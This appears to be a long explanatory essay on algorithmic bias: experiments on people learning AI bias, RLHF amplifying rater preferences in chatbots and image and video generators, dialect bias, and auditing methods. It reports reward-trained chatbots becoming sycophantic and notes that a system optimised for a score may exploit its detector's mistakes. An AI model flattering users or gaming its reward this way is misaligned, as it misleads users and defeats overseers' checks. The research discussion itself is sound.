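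| Whose answers participants saw | What they believed | "More sad" in the last block | How often they switched after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | AI | 61.4% | 32.7% |
| The network's | Another person | 55.3% | 16.8% |
| Another person's | AI | 54.6% | 31.8% |
| Another person's | Another person | No significant rise | 11.3% |

When people thought an AI had produced the human answers, they deferred to them almost as often as to the network's. The largest shift occurred when the answers had the network's stronger bias and people believed they came from an AI. A caseworker who assumes that software is objective may therefore learn more of its bias than one who knows that it copies colleagues' judgements.

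The same learning can improve people's judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. After working with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large relative to participants' initial performance.

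### From sad faces to social prejudice

In the face experiment a small bias grew, but it was a general tendency to see sadness, not a prejudice against any group. A later experiment involved a bias towards a particular group. When Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races make up only 44.3% of financial managers.

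Participants looked at photos of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing some of the generated images and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

This is evidence that a biased system can strengthen a social stereotype, at least briefly. But guessing who holds a job is different from deciding who deserves one, and the researchers did not measure how long the effect lasted. They also did not train a new model on the participants' later choices, so the experiment tested only the half of the loop in which the machine influences people. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) thought it had not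 yet been shown that working with AI raises stereotyping above people's existing level.

### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

Reward models create a different problem. A reward model might reproduce its raters' preferences exactly, with no enlargement, but developers then train a chatbot or image generator to get high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for the ideal result of this training. If r is an output's score, then

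new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Developers usually penalise a system for moving too far from its original behaviour, and β is large when that penalty is weak.

Suppose an image generator shows a man in half of its pictures of doctors. Raters see pairs of equally good pictures and choose the man 52 times in 100. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the man's picture scores higher by the logarithm of 52/48, or about 0.08. The formula then gives these results for the invented generator:

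| β | Share of pictures showing a man |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 50 | 98% |

When β is 1, the generator matches the raters. At higher values, it goes far beyond them, although nobody has changed the reward model.

Developers can also leave the generator unchanged, produce several pictures and keep the one with the highest score. If half the generator's pictures showed women, and every picture of a man scored slightly above every picture of a woman, the best of ten would show a woman only when all ten did, about once in 1,000 attempts. In practice, the effect would be weaker because differences in quality would often outweigh such a small gap.

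Optimisation enlarges only some biases. By the formula, a feature becomes more common only if outputs with it have more weight, e^(βr), on average than outputs without it. Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. On roughly 30–40% of questions, reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the mistake. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

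Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that deducts just enough from the scores of unwanted outputs to stop training from making them more common. In the example of the invented doctors, it takes 0.08 from the score of every picture of a man. The researchers have not tried the correction in a full training run, and they warn that it needs a reliable detector for the unwanted feature. A system trained to score highly may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

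### Women and race in generated images

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, examined the effect of this pressure on image generators, which turn random noise into pictures. Different noise gives a different picture. The researchers left the generator unchanged and adjusted the noise over 100 steps to raise the picture's score from a reward model. They then compared the pictures from before and after.

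Some requests named a person's sex and an ordinary activity, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. After adjustments using PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, an automatic classifier flagged more of the pictures as sexual or otherwise unsuitable. The share flagged rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Some adjustments removed a woman's clothes or gave her a sexualised pose.

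Other requests named only a job, such as "doctor". The researchers began with noise that produced people of different races and both sexes. Optimising for ImageReward, another model trained on people's choices, turned 39% of the pictures classified as female into ones classified as male. Optimising for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, did the same to 26%.

The changes in apparent race were even larger. The neutral score in the last row depends only on how much fine detail an image has.

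| Score being maximised | Black to white | Asian to white | White to another group |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS (trained on people's choices) | 86.1% | 93.2% | 0.9% |
| ImageReward (trained on people's choices) | 80.5% | 83.7% | 3.3% |
| CLIP (trained on captions) | 32.8% | 40.1% | 13.4% |
| PickScore (trained on people's choices) | 8.0% | 30.6% | 21.6% |
| Neutral score | 10.4% | 15.0% | 9.7% |

Some people in the pictures changed race even under the neutral score, so a change after optimisation is not always due to a biased reward model. HPS and ImageReward caused far more of these changes and removed most of the racial diversity. PickScore changed black people to white slightly less often than the neutral score did, but it performed worst on sexualised images. An auditor who checked for only one of these problems could therefore approve a reward model that fails badly on the other.

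Abdel Magid and colleagues think that reward models give higher scores to whatever is most common. For pictures of people at work, the sex that scored higher tended to be the one that makes up most of that occupation in the United States. The models sometimes gave men's faces higher scores for jobs that women mostly do, but never gave women's faces higher scores for jobs that men mostly do. HPS and ImageReward gave white faces the highest scores even when the description was unflattering, such as "dishonest", so the scores do not simply reflect a link between white people and positive descriptions.

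Raters cannot be the only source of the bias, because HPS and PickScore both started from CLIP, which learned from captions rather than ratings. The exact percentages depend on how accurately a version of CLIP classified race and sex in the images. The researchers tested only generators that produce an image in one step, and did not retrain them, so the effects may differ in other systems.

### From people's choices to finished videos

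Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, retrained a video generator and traced the bias from raters' choices to the generator's videos. They began with two public collections of choices between images. In HPDv2, raters tended to prefer images of men for 18 of the 26 activities, such as driving or cooking, that had enough data. In Pick-a-Pic, raters tended to prefer images of women for 11 of 18 activities.

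The reward models trained on these choices showed the same biases. HPSv2.0, trained on HPDv2, scored images of men higher by 0.60 standard deviations on average. PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, scored images of women higher by 0.12. A newer model, HPSv2.1, also slightly favoured women, but its training data are not public. Cai and colleagues then tuned copies of one video generator with each reward model and requested videos of people doing 42 activities, without specifying the person's gender.

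| Reward model used for tuning | Its preference, in standard deviations | Share of people shown who were men |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 towards men | 96% |
| PickScore | 0.12 towards women | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 towards women | 61% |

Slight preferences for women changed the videos a great deal, and the result was more balanced because the generator had shown so few women. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, a neutral reward model would have left the share of men at 90%. Cai and colleagues also trained a reward model on 2.94 million artificial choices that always favoured the woman, and the resulting videos still showed men 65% of the time.

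It isn't always possible to predict from one reward model whether tuning will increase or reduce a bias. The published video generator T2V-Turbo used HPSv2.1 and two other scoring models, and it showed men about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for the generator it was built from. Balance can also improve for one attribute while it worsens for another. When a request just said "a person", two videos of the same activity had a 14% chance of showing people of different ethnicities before tuning with HPSv2.1 and a 10% chance afterward.

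Counting women also doesn't show how a system portrays them. PickScore made women more common in these videos, but in Abdel Magid and colleagues' pictures it sexualised women more than any other reward model did.

### When preference training changes little

Training on preferences can also leave a bias almost unchanged. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, on people's judgements of which answers were more helpful or less harmful. They used three methods, one that uses a reward model and two that learn directly from those judgements.

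To look for hidden racial bias, they gave the model tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English. They then measured how likely it was to describe the writer with each of a list of traits, such as "brilliant". The score for a trait was the average of

log [P(trait | African American English) / P(trait | Standard American English)]

so a positive score means that the model linked the trait more strongly to African American English. For open bias, they named the racial group instead of using dialect.

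Before training, the model linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits to African American English, and neutral ones to Standard American English. All three methods left this pattern largely in place, as did training for three times as long, using other sets of comparisons, and rewriting the comparisons in African American English. Individual scores changed, but the overall pattern remained because the scores for favourable and unfavourable traits moved together. After one method, the average trait score rose by 0.175, so a typical trait became about 19% more likely for African American English relative to Standard American English.

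Open bias changed more easily, though it was harder to measure because few words name a racial group. The change was not clearly an improvement, since the five traits most strongly linked to African Americans were still unfavourable on average in every model.

Meta's Llama 3 Instruct had much more training than the researchers could provide. It came closest to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike when the tweets had the same meaning, but it linked nearly every trait more strongly to Standard American English. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that the extra training reduced some biases and introduced others. They also found that preference training can strengthen hidden bias.

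These results fit the account of optimisation given by Shapira and colleagues. Comparisons of helpful and harmful answers may rarely depend on what a model assumes about someone's dialect, in which case training would do little to strengthen or weaken those assumptions. Barnhart and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also adjusted only a small part of each model, and larger or newer models may respond differently. Even so, a developer who wants to remove a hidden prejudice should not expect general harmlessness training to do so, and needs to measure that prejudice separately.

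## Why a learned rule can look objective

A computer's score can seem less suspect than a caseworker's opinion, so people are less likely to check it for prejudice. This trust is partly deserved because a fixed model, unlike a caseworker, gives identical files the same score at the start of the day and at the end of a long shift, and anyone with access can run it again a year later to check. But a model can apply a prejudice just as consistently.

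### Consistent and unfair

Suppose an office randomly assigns each application to one of ten assessors. Seven are fair, and three take 10 points off anyone with a foreign name. A model trained on all their scores learns the average, so it takes 3 points off every applicant with a foreign name.

| Fair score of an applicant with a foreign name | Chance that an assessor rejects them | Chance that the model rejects them |
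|---|---|---|
| 2 points above the pass mark | 30% | 100% |
| 5 points above the pass mark | 30% | 0% |
| 12 points above the pass mark | 0% | 0% |

The model helps the applicant in the second row but rejects the one in the first. With human assessors, the rejected applicant could have applied again and been assigned a fairer one. The model gives that applicant the same result on every attempt and at every office that uses it.

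### Choices that disappear into a score

In the first kidney study, a 30-year-old who rarely drank and had skin cancer in remission received a score of 0.236. The score looks like a measurement of the patient, but it also depends on the researchers' decisions about which question to ask, which attributes to show, whom to recruit and how to combine the answers. Freedman's later method combined the same answers differently and changed every kind of patient's chances.

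The researchers published all these decisions, but a hospital clerk who saw only 0.236 on a screen would not know about them or know that some judges had preferred a different patient.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) warn in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that such systems can have a "veneer of unimpeachable objectivity". A police force may want a model to help it hire good officers, but the model's developer has to choose something specific to predict. If the developer chooses arrests, the model will favour applicants who are likely to make many arrests over those who would build good relations with residents.

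The choice of inputs can also introduce bias. An employer might collect rankings of four-year colleges, which white students attend at higher rates, but not of two-year colleges, which black students attend at higher rates. The model could then recognise a strong college only for applicants from four-year colleges, and its scores would not show that information was missing for the others.

### Advice with an algorithm's label

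People also give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three experiments with 1,500 people, who estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw some advice and then estimated again. The label on the advice attributed it either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 people. The researchers measured

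weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

so someone who first says 100, sees advice of 200 and changes to 150 gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

In the first experiment, the advice was always correct and only the label differed. Labelling the advice as an algorithm's raised the weight people gave it by about 0.11 on easy photographs and by a further 0.04 on hard ones. In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight, and the drop was larger when they thought it came from an algorithm (14 percentage points) than from the crowd (11 points).

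People do not blindly follow an algorithm when they can see that its answer is wrong. The number of objects in a photograph has a correct answer, so a viewer can tell when an estimate is far too high. A caseworker has no such check on a score for how much someone deserves help.

People also seem to defer less to a system when they know how often it errs. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person after seeing an algorithm's verdict. The verdict shifted their threshold for saying "same" by 0.45 on a statistical scale when they knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy. In a second study, which gave participants an accuracy rate, the shift was 0.16 to 0.25. A developer of a preference-learning system can usually report only how often the system agrees with its human judges. High agreement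 did not prevent bias at St George's, because the panel itself was prejudiced.

### Reviewers who miss a bias

Many organisations ask a person to review a model's scores, but this protects applicants only if the reviewer notices when something is wrong. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) tested whether reviewers do, using 260 German speakers, most with no recruitment experience. Participants reviewed eight applicants for each of two jobs and could change the score shown for each one. For half of the participants, applicants with Turkish names and photographs scored 10% lower than equally qualified Germans and never reached the final selection.

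When the researchers later asked about bias, only 54 of the 130 people who had seen the biased scores said that the algorithm favoured Germans. Fifteen of the 130 who had seen fair scores said the same, which suggests that some of the 54 were guessing.

Participants changed the biased scores by about a quarter more than others changed the fair ones. On average, their changes raised the Turkish applicants by about six points relative to the Germans they matched, removing more than half of the penalty. In the fair version, the rise was less than two points. But people who changed the scores more were no more likely to report a bias, so many may have corrected individual scores without seeing the pattern. If so, they would have had no reason to warn anyone about the system.

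Participants with more negative attitudes towards Turkish people were less likely to notice the bias, though these attitudes explained only about 5% of the variation. Experienced recruiters might do better than this sample, but they might also have less time for each file.

### Seeing one's own bias in a machine

People find bias more easily when someone tells them what to look for. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) examines whether people recognise their own prejudices in a model trained on their choices. The nine experiments involved more than 6,000 people (Boston University, *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*).

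In the first experiment, participants rated how likely they were to rent various Airbnb homes. Each listing showed a star rating and a host's name, chosen to sound distinctively white or African American. The researchers then told participants that a host's race can influence how likely people say they are to rent, showed them a set of these ratings and asked how likely it was, from 1 to 7, that bias had affected the ratings. Some people saw their own ratings, correctly labelled. Others saw their own ratings labelled as an algorithm's or another person's, or saw the ratings of a real algorithm trained on their answers.

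Participants saw more bias in ratings they attributed to an algorithm than in ratings they knew were their own, even when the two were identical. The same pattern appeared for sex, age and attractiveness, and in ratings of drivers as well as hosts. It persisted when participants could earn a cash bonus for matching the judgement of someone else who had seen the same ratings. It also appeared among participants from the disadvantaged group.

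Participants saw as much bias in ratings they attributed to other people as in ratings they attributed to algorithms, so the results do not show a special suspicion of machines. In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge attributes the difference to the evidence people use. People judging themselves try to recall whether they thought about race, and usually conclude that they did not, but they have to judge anyone else by the results. Participants were equally willing to admit that star ratings had influenced them, which suggests that self-protection also plays a part.

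In the final experiment, participants could correct the ratings. They were more likely to do so when they thought the ratings came from an algorithm, which made the corrected ratings less biased. An organisation could use this by training a model on its assessors' past decisions and showing them the pattern in those decisions, without using the model to make decisions. However, the experiments concerned holiday homes and drivers, and participants lost nothing by correcting the ratings.

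### Less outrage at an algorithm

People may recognise discrimination by an algorithm and still object to it less strongly than discrimination by a person. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women. An external audit had traced the problem to the first stage of screening, where either an algorithm or a human specialist systematically gave women lower ratings. The table shows average answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The outrage figures come from a study of 770 people, and the rest from a separate study of 230.

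| Participants' view | Algorithm | Human specialist |
|---|---|---|
| It was objective | 51 | 25 |
| It discriminated | 80 | 89 |
| Prejudice motivated it | 54 | 72 |
| I am outraged by its actions | 61 | 73 |

Participants rated the algorithm as about twice as objective as the human, even though they had just read that it marked women down. They rated its objectivity only at the midpoint of the scale, however, and most accepted that it discriminated. They were less outraged by the algorithm than by the human, and the difference in perceived prejudice statistically accounted for this whole gap. An initial sample of 240 had not shown a clear difference in outrage, so the researchers enlarged it. Five further studies also found less outrage at algorithms, but the effect was small in the largest, which had 1,503 participants in the UK.

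Across the project, participants were also less likely to hold a company legally liable when its algorithm was at fault. This could make a learned rule convenient for an organisation that wants to avoid blame, whether or not the rule is fairer.

Other studies have not always found this benefit for algorithms. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies, with 1,252 people, in which participants thought sexism motivated an algorithm more than a human who did the same thing. This contradicts the earlier result on motive, and one of the researchers worked on both projects. *Artificial fairness?*, a study of police decisions, found no difference in how biased people thought an algorithm and a human officer were. Participants in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed* expected AI to be more impartial than people, but most still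 wanted people to decide who gets what.

Most of the other findings are compatible because they concern different situations. The reviewers of hiring scores had to notice a bias without being warned of it, and most failed. Celiktutan and colleagues named the possible bias and showed participants many ratings at once, which made the pattern easier to see. In the studies by Bigman and colleagues, an audit had already established the discrimination, so participants only had to decide how much it mattered. A person could easily miss a bias in a stream of individual scores, recognise it in a summary, and then blame the software less than they would blame a colleague.

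### When an office says the public decided

An organisation can present a rule trained on a survey as the public's choice as well as a computer's, which can give the rule further authority. LibreTexts' *Algorithmic Bias*, an online textbook chapter, warns that people may give algorithms more authority than human experts, without good reason, because they assume algorithms are neutral. A claim of public backing can also give unwarranted authority to a ranking that people still dispute.

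A patient who learns that a committee gave drinkers low priority can ask its members for their reasons. If the hospital says that the public decided, the patient has nobody to ask, and objecting may seem like rejecting a fair vote. But in the kidney study, for example, participants only chose between pairs of patients. Nobody asked them to approve the final ranking, or to decide whether drinkers who were already hard to match should bear most of its effects. A hospital that claimed public support for the whole policy would greatly overstate what the answers show.

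There is indirect evidence that such a claim would influence people. Participants in the photograph experiments moved their estimates considerably towards the average of 5,000 other people's, although less than towards the algorithm's. Bogert and colleagues did not test advice that carried both labels, and counting people in a photograph is not a moral question.

Asking the public can still give a rule some legitimate authority. Committees that set priorities in private may have consulted nobody, and a published survey at least lets critics see the questions and challenge them. An organisation that wants to claim public support for a finished rule could show a representative sample of the public how the rule would affect different patients and ask whether they accept it.

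### Why an algorithm may be easier to challenge

Kleinberg and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, because investigators can examine and test a program in ways they can't with a person. Managers accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why they preferred one applicant. Comparing similar applicants often fails too. If a firm has hired 10 people in five years and 20 qualifications might matter, investigators may find no two applicants who are alike in everything but race.

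Statistics about many decisions may not prove bias in any one of them. In McCleskey v. Kemp (1987), a black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer presented evidence that Georgia imposed the death penalty at a higher rate when the offender was black and the victim white. The US Supreme Court rejected his challenge because he had not proved discrimination in his own case.

An investigator can change one detail of an application and run it through a program again as often as necessary. Collier's test at St George's measured the penalties more exactly than interviews with the panel could have.

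Kleinberg and colleagues also distinguish the program that scores applicants from the training procedure that produced it. Developers have to choose what the system should predict, and investigators can question that choice. Suppose a company says it trained its model to predict punctuality because it values punctuality most. If punctuality has never counted for much in its annual staff reviews, the explanation looks like an excuse. Investigators can also train their own model on the same data. If theirs predicts the chosen outcome much better, the company may have tampered with its model or built it carelessly.

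This last check is much weaker for a system that learns from judgements. An investigator who honestly retrained a model on the St George's panel's decisions would have reproduced the panel's prejudice, so the original program would have passed the check. Kleinberg and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that training on human judgements may be the most important way developers create a disparate impact by accident. Investigators therefore have to ask why the developer chose those judgements as the label. The developer may answer that the public decided, and proving discrimination may then depend on challenging that claim of public backing.

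### The access this requires

What an investigator can prove depends on what the organisation has kept and is willing, or obliged, to share.

| What the investigator has | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The decision in one case | Nothing about how the rule treats anyone else |
| Decisions about many people, and their groups | The size of a gap, but not its cause |
| The model, to run on any case | Whether changing one attribute changes the score |
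| The training data and a record of the developer's choices | Which judgements, inputs and outcome produced the rule |
| All of these, and the means to retrain the model | How the gap would change under other choices |

The argument by Kleinberg and colleagues assumes what the last row describes. It applies to systems whose training data, training procedure and scoring model are all fixed and stored. It often doesn't cover search engines and online advertising, because new data arrive so quickly that the company may keep no copy of the model that made a particular decision. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to keep these materials and make them available for testing. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

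Outsiders often have much less access. Bigman and colleagues point out that companies usually own these algorithms and do not share them with the public. Agan's team could study Facebook's News Feed only through its users' screens. At St George's, some staff did not know what the program contained, and rejected applicants had no way to test it. The access auditors can demand depends on the law.

A company may store everything it used to train a preference-learning system and still lack what an investigator needs. The records often omit who the judges were, what instructions they received and which answers they could not give, and running the model again cannot recover this information.

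## Reading the learned rule and its training data

An auditor with good access can start by looking inside the system. Some priority rules are short lists of weights, so anyone can see how much each attribute counts. The models that score chatbot answers have millions or billions of weights with no individual meaning, so it is usually more useful to study the choices they learned from.

### What the kidney weights reveal

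The simpler model in the first kidney study has only three weights, each of which multiplies a patient's score:

score = 0.089 (if aged 70) × 0.132 (if a heavy drinker) × 0.291 (if skin cancer is in remission)

A factor that does not apply counts as 1, so a 30-year-old who rarely drinks and has never had cancer scores 1.

These figures come from a table in which Freedman and colleagues seem to have printed the scores in the wrong rows. The table gives 0.291 to a young heavy drinker, 0.132 to a young patient with cancer and 0.089 to a young patient with both problems. In this kind of model, the last score should be the product of the other two, which is 0.038, but the table gives that score to a 70-year-old with neither problem. The rows run from the most to the least popular profile, while the scores seem to be in order of the profiles' ID numbers. Matching the scores to the profiles by ID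 number makes all four products correct. An auditor who used the printed table would conclude that cancer lowered a patient's priority more than drinking did, which is the opposite of what participants chose.

| Attribute | Multiplies the score by | How often the model expects people to choose this patient over one who differs only in this attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 70 instead of 30 | 0.089 | 8% |
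| Five drinks a day instead of one a month | 0.132 | 12% |
| Skin cancer in remission instead of no other major problem | 0.291 | 23% |

The sizes of the weights depend on the values the researchers picked. Age has the strongest effect, but the survey compared patients 40 years apart. If the effect were spread evenly over those years, a ten-year gap would multiply the score by about 0.55, and cancer would count for more than age.

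A single weight can also hide differences between patients. In the study's other model, which gives each profile its own score, cancer multiplies a young patient's score by 0.24 if the patient rarely drinks and by 0.35 if the patient drinks heavily. The three-weight model uses 0.29 for both.

### Why a clean list of inputs proves little

None of the three weights concerns race or sex, but an auditor can't infer from this how the rule would treat different races or sexes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has 100 patients from group A and 100 from group B, all in equal need. Its rule gives a score of 0.3 to patients with a certain illness on their health record and 1 to everyone else. The patient's group is not an input to the rule.

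| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the illness on record | 10 | 40 |
| Patients without it | 90 | 60 |
| Average priority | (90 × 1 + 10 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.93 | (60 × 1 + 40 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.72 |
| Expected number treated, if the hospital has 100 places | 60 | 40 |

The last row reflects the hospital's random draw of 100 patients from the 150 who tie for first place. As in the kidney exchange, the order of the scores matters more than their size. Raising the lower score from 0.3 to 0.9 would change the averages to 0.99 and 0.96 without changing who comes first.

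Whether the rule is unfair depends on why the records differ. If the illness makes treatment less effective, the hospital has a reason to consider it. But group B's doctors may test for the illness more often, in which case the rule penalises patients for having been tested.

With images or free text, even the developer may not know what the inputs contain. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) describes models that learned to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays taken at three American sites. The models had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians placed on patients, because its position revealed the site and pneumonia was more common at some sites than at others. A list of the models' inputs would have shown only an X-ray, so checking it would not have exposed the problem.

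### Testing for proxies

To test for proxies, an auditor can train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the permitted inputs. This requires knowing that attribute for at least a sample of people. The auditor trains the model on part of the sample, tests it on the rest and compares its accuracy with that of guessing.

In the invented hospital, the best prediction puts patients with the illness on record in group B and all others in group A. This is right for 40 + 90 = 130 of the 200 patients, or 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. A real test should use all the inputs together, since inputs that are weak predictors individually can be a strong predictor in combination. The auditor can then leave out one input at a time to find which ones help predict the group.

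High accuracy means that the inputs contain information about the group, but the rule may not use it. To find out whether it does, the auditor can repeat the test with only the rule's final scores as the input. In the hospital, the accuracy is again 65%, because the score depends entirely on the health record. If the rule gave the record no weight, every patient would have the same score and the accuracy would drop to 50%.

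Low accuracy does not show that an input is harmless either. As Sharma's yes-or-no field illustrates, an input can reveal a great deal about a few people even if it reveals little about most. The prediction for the invented hospital is only moderately accurate overall, but the rule moves patients with the illness on record down the list, and 80% of them come from group B.

### What removing an input costs

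If the hospital removed the illness from its rule, it would expect to treat 50 patients from each group. Suppose the illness does reduce the benefit of treatment, so that patients who have it gain six years of life on average and the others gain ten. Under the original rule, 100 treatments add 1,000 years. Without the illness in the rule, about 25 of the 100 treatments go to patients who have it, and the total falls to 900 years. If the record of the illness only reflects how often doctors test for it, removing it does not lower the total.

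Removing the protected attribute itself sometimes reduces bias. Hertwig and colleagues cite research in which masking names and pronouns during training made a language program fairer without harming its overall performance, and in which removing gendered words from clinical notes reduced gender bias. In other cases, removal hurts the group it is meant to protect. Women released before trial reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores sex overestimates the danger women pose. Adding sex to the model would allow courts to detain fewer people, particularly women, without making the public less safe.

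That argument applies to models that predict what people will do. A model that copies judges would use sex to reproduce whatever the judges thought of women. But deleting the attribute before training may not remove the judges' prejudice, because the model can still learn it through a proxy.

Suppose the hospital's assessors take 10 points off everyone in group B and ignore the illness. A developer trains a model on their scores without including anyone's group in the data. Of the 50 patients with the illness, 40 are in group B, so the 50 lose an average of 8 points. Of the 150 patients without it, 60 are in group B, so the 150 lose an average of 4. The model therefore learns to take 4 points off for the illness, and it penalises the ten patients in group A who have it.

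If the training data record each patient's group, the model can attribute all 10 points to the group and none to the illness. The developer can then score every new patient as if they belonged to group A. This removes only the prejudice attributed to the group, so any penalty the assessors gave out of contempt for the illness itself would remain.

### When an extra input makes decisions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model every available input can do harm when the labels are biased. Developers often do this, assuming that a useless input will do no harm. In the paper's main example, a court wants to know who will commit another crime, but its data record only who the police arrested.

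Suppose two areas have 1,000 residents each, and half of the residents in each area commit crimes every year. The police arrest 40% of offenders a year in one area and 20% in the other, and never arrest anyone innocent. The table is based on these invented numbers and covers the people who were not arrested in the first year.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest in the first year | 800 | 900 |
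| Offenders among them | 300 (37.5%) | 400 (44.4%) |
| Arrests among them in the second year | 120 (15.0%) | 80 (8.9%) |

Among people with clean records, those in the heavily policed area are more likely to be arrested later but less likely to be offenders, because a clean record is better evidence of innocence where the police catch more offenders. A model that uses where people live will predict arrests more accurately, but a court that treats its scores as a measure of danger will wrongly rank these residents as more dangerous than those in the less policed area.

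Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a general rule. A developer should leave out an input if, among people who are alike in the other inputs, it is associated with the label in one direction and with the truth in the other. Their theorem also covers less extreme cases. For an input with a straight-line effect, it implies

change in average squared error = (c² − 2bc) × v

where c is the input's effect on the label, b is its effect on the truth, and v is how much the input varies among people who are otherwise alike. A positive result means that adding the input makes predictions of the truth worse. If an input seems to be worth 10 points according to the labels but is really worth 4, the bracket is 100 − 80 = 20, so the developer should leave it out. If it is really worth 6, the bracket is −20 and the input helps. The input has to be worth more than half of what it appears to be worth.

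The researchers tested the idea on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. One model predicted future arrests from a person's age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Because nobody knows who reoffended, the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The model without location did better whenever people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere, and the model with location did better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. It is impossible to tell from the data which assumption is true, so the choice of inputs depends on a theory of how the police work.

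A second test, which did not need simulated outcomes, used data based on a commercial system that selects patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Because access to care is unequal, health systems spend less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, so cost is a biased label for need. One model predicted future costs from all 150 inputs, which covered patients' health, past costs and demographic details. A simpler model used only the 128 inputs about current health. Whatever the number of places in the extra-care programme, the simpler model selected more black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. The dataset imitates real patient records to protect confidentiality, so the exact numbers could differ in a real hospital.

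The names and birthplaces in the St George's program were probably inputs of this kind. They helped it agree with the selection panel but probably did not help it predict who would make a good doctor. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend particular caution with inputs that have no direct bearing on the outcome. They also suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample, even one too small to train a model, and using it to compare different sets of inputs. An organisation that trains a system on its staff's judgements could use a sample of reconsidered decisions for this comparison.

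### Testing the judges with randomised profiles

An auditor can also test the people whose judgements trained the system. Attributes are often correlated in old files. For example, applicants with foreign names may also have attended different schools, so it is hard to tell which of the two an assessor reacted to. The auditor can separate these attributes by generating profiles that combine them at random and asking judges to choose between the profiles or score them. The auditor can then estimate how much each attribute changes the judges' decisions.

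The Moral Machine separated the effects of different attributes by randomising them. The kidney survey separated them without randomising, by asking everyone about every possible pair of its eight profiles. Young patients were therefore no more likely than old ones to be drinkers or to have had cancer. The published results imply that when two patients differed in age, participants chose the younger one about 84% of the time, averaged over every combination of the other attributes. They chose the lighter drinker in 78% of the pairs that differed in drinking, and the patient without cancer in 66% of the pairs that differed in health. These percentages do not rely on the Bradley–Terry model, and they rank the three attributes in the same order as the fitted weights.

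Hertwig and colleagues describe a study that used varied cases to learn what people think a rule should ignore. Participants decided whether to remove posts containing harmful misinformation and suspend the accounts that shared them. Their decisions depended on the topic, the severity of the harm and whether the account had shared such misinformation before. The account's political leaning and number of followers made almost no difference. Hertwig and colleagues therefore suggest withholding such personal attributes from an automated moderator.

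An auditor can look for prejudice by adding a protected attribute, such as a name that suggests ethnicity. Suppose caseworkers approve 60% of 1,000 files with one kind of name and 52% of 1,000 similar files with another. If the auditor assigned the names at random, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap of eight percentage points. With only 100 files of each kind, chance could easily produce the same gap.

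The method tests only the attributes on the auditor's list. It also tests the judges available today, who may not have made the decisions in the training data. Judges who know they are being studied may be more careful than usual, so it is better to mix the test files into their ordinary work where this is ethical. The method measures how judges react to an attribute but doesn't explain why, as with the kidney survey's result on drinking.

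### Describing in words what a dataset rewards

Chatbot raters compare long texts that differ in hundreds of ways, so nobody can list all the relevant attributes in advance. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that infers a list of principles from pairs of texts and a record of which text in each pair the judge preferred. A language model reads each pair and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as picking the more polite answer. The program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The language model then predicts which text each principle would favour in every pair, and the program discards principles that don't help to predict the judges' choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs.

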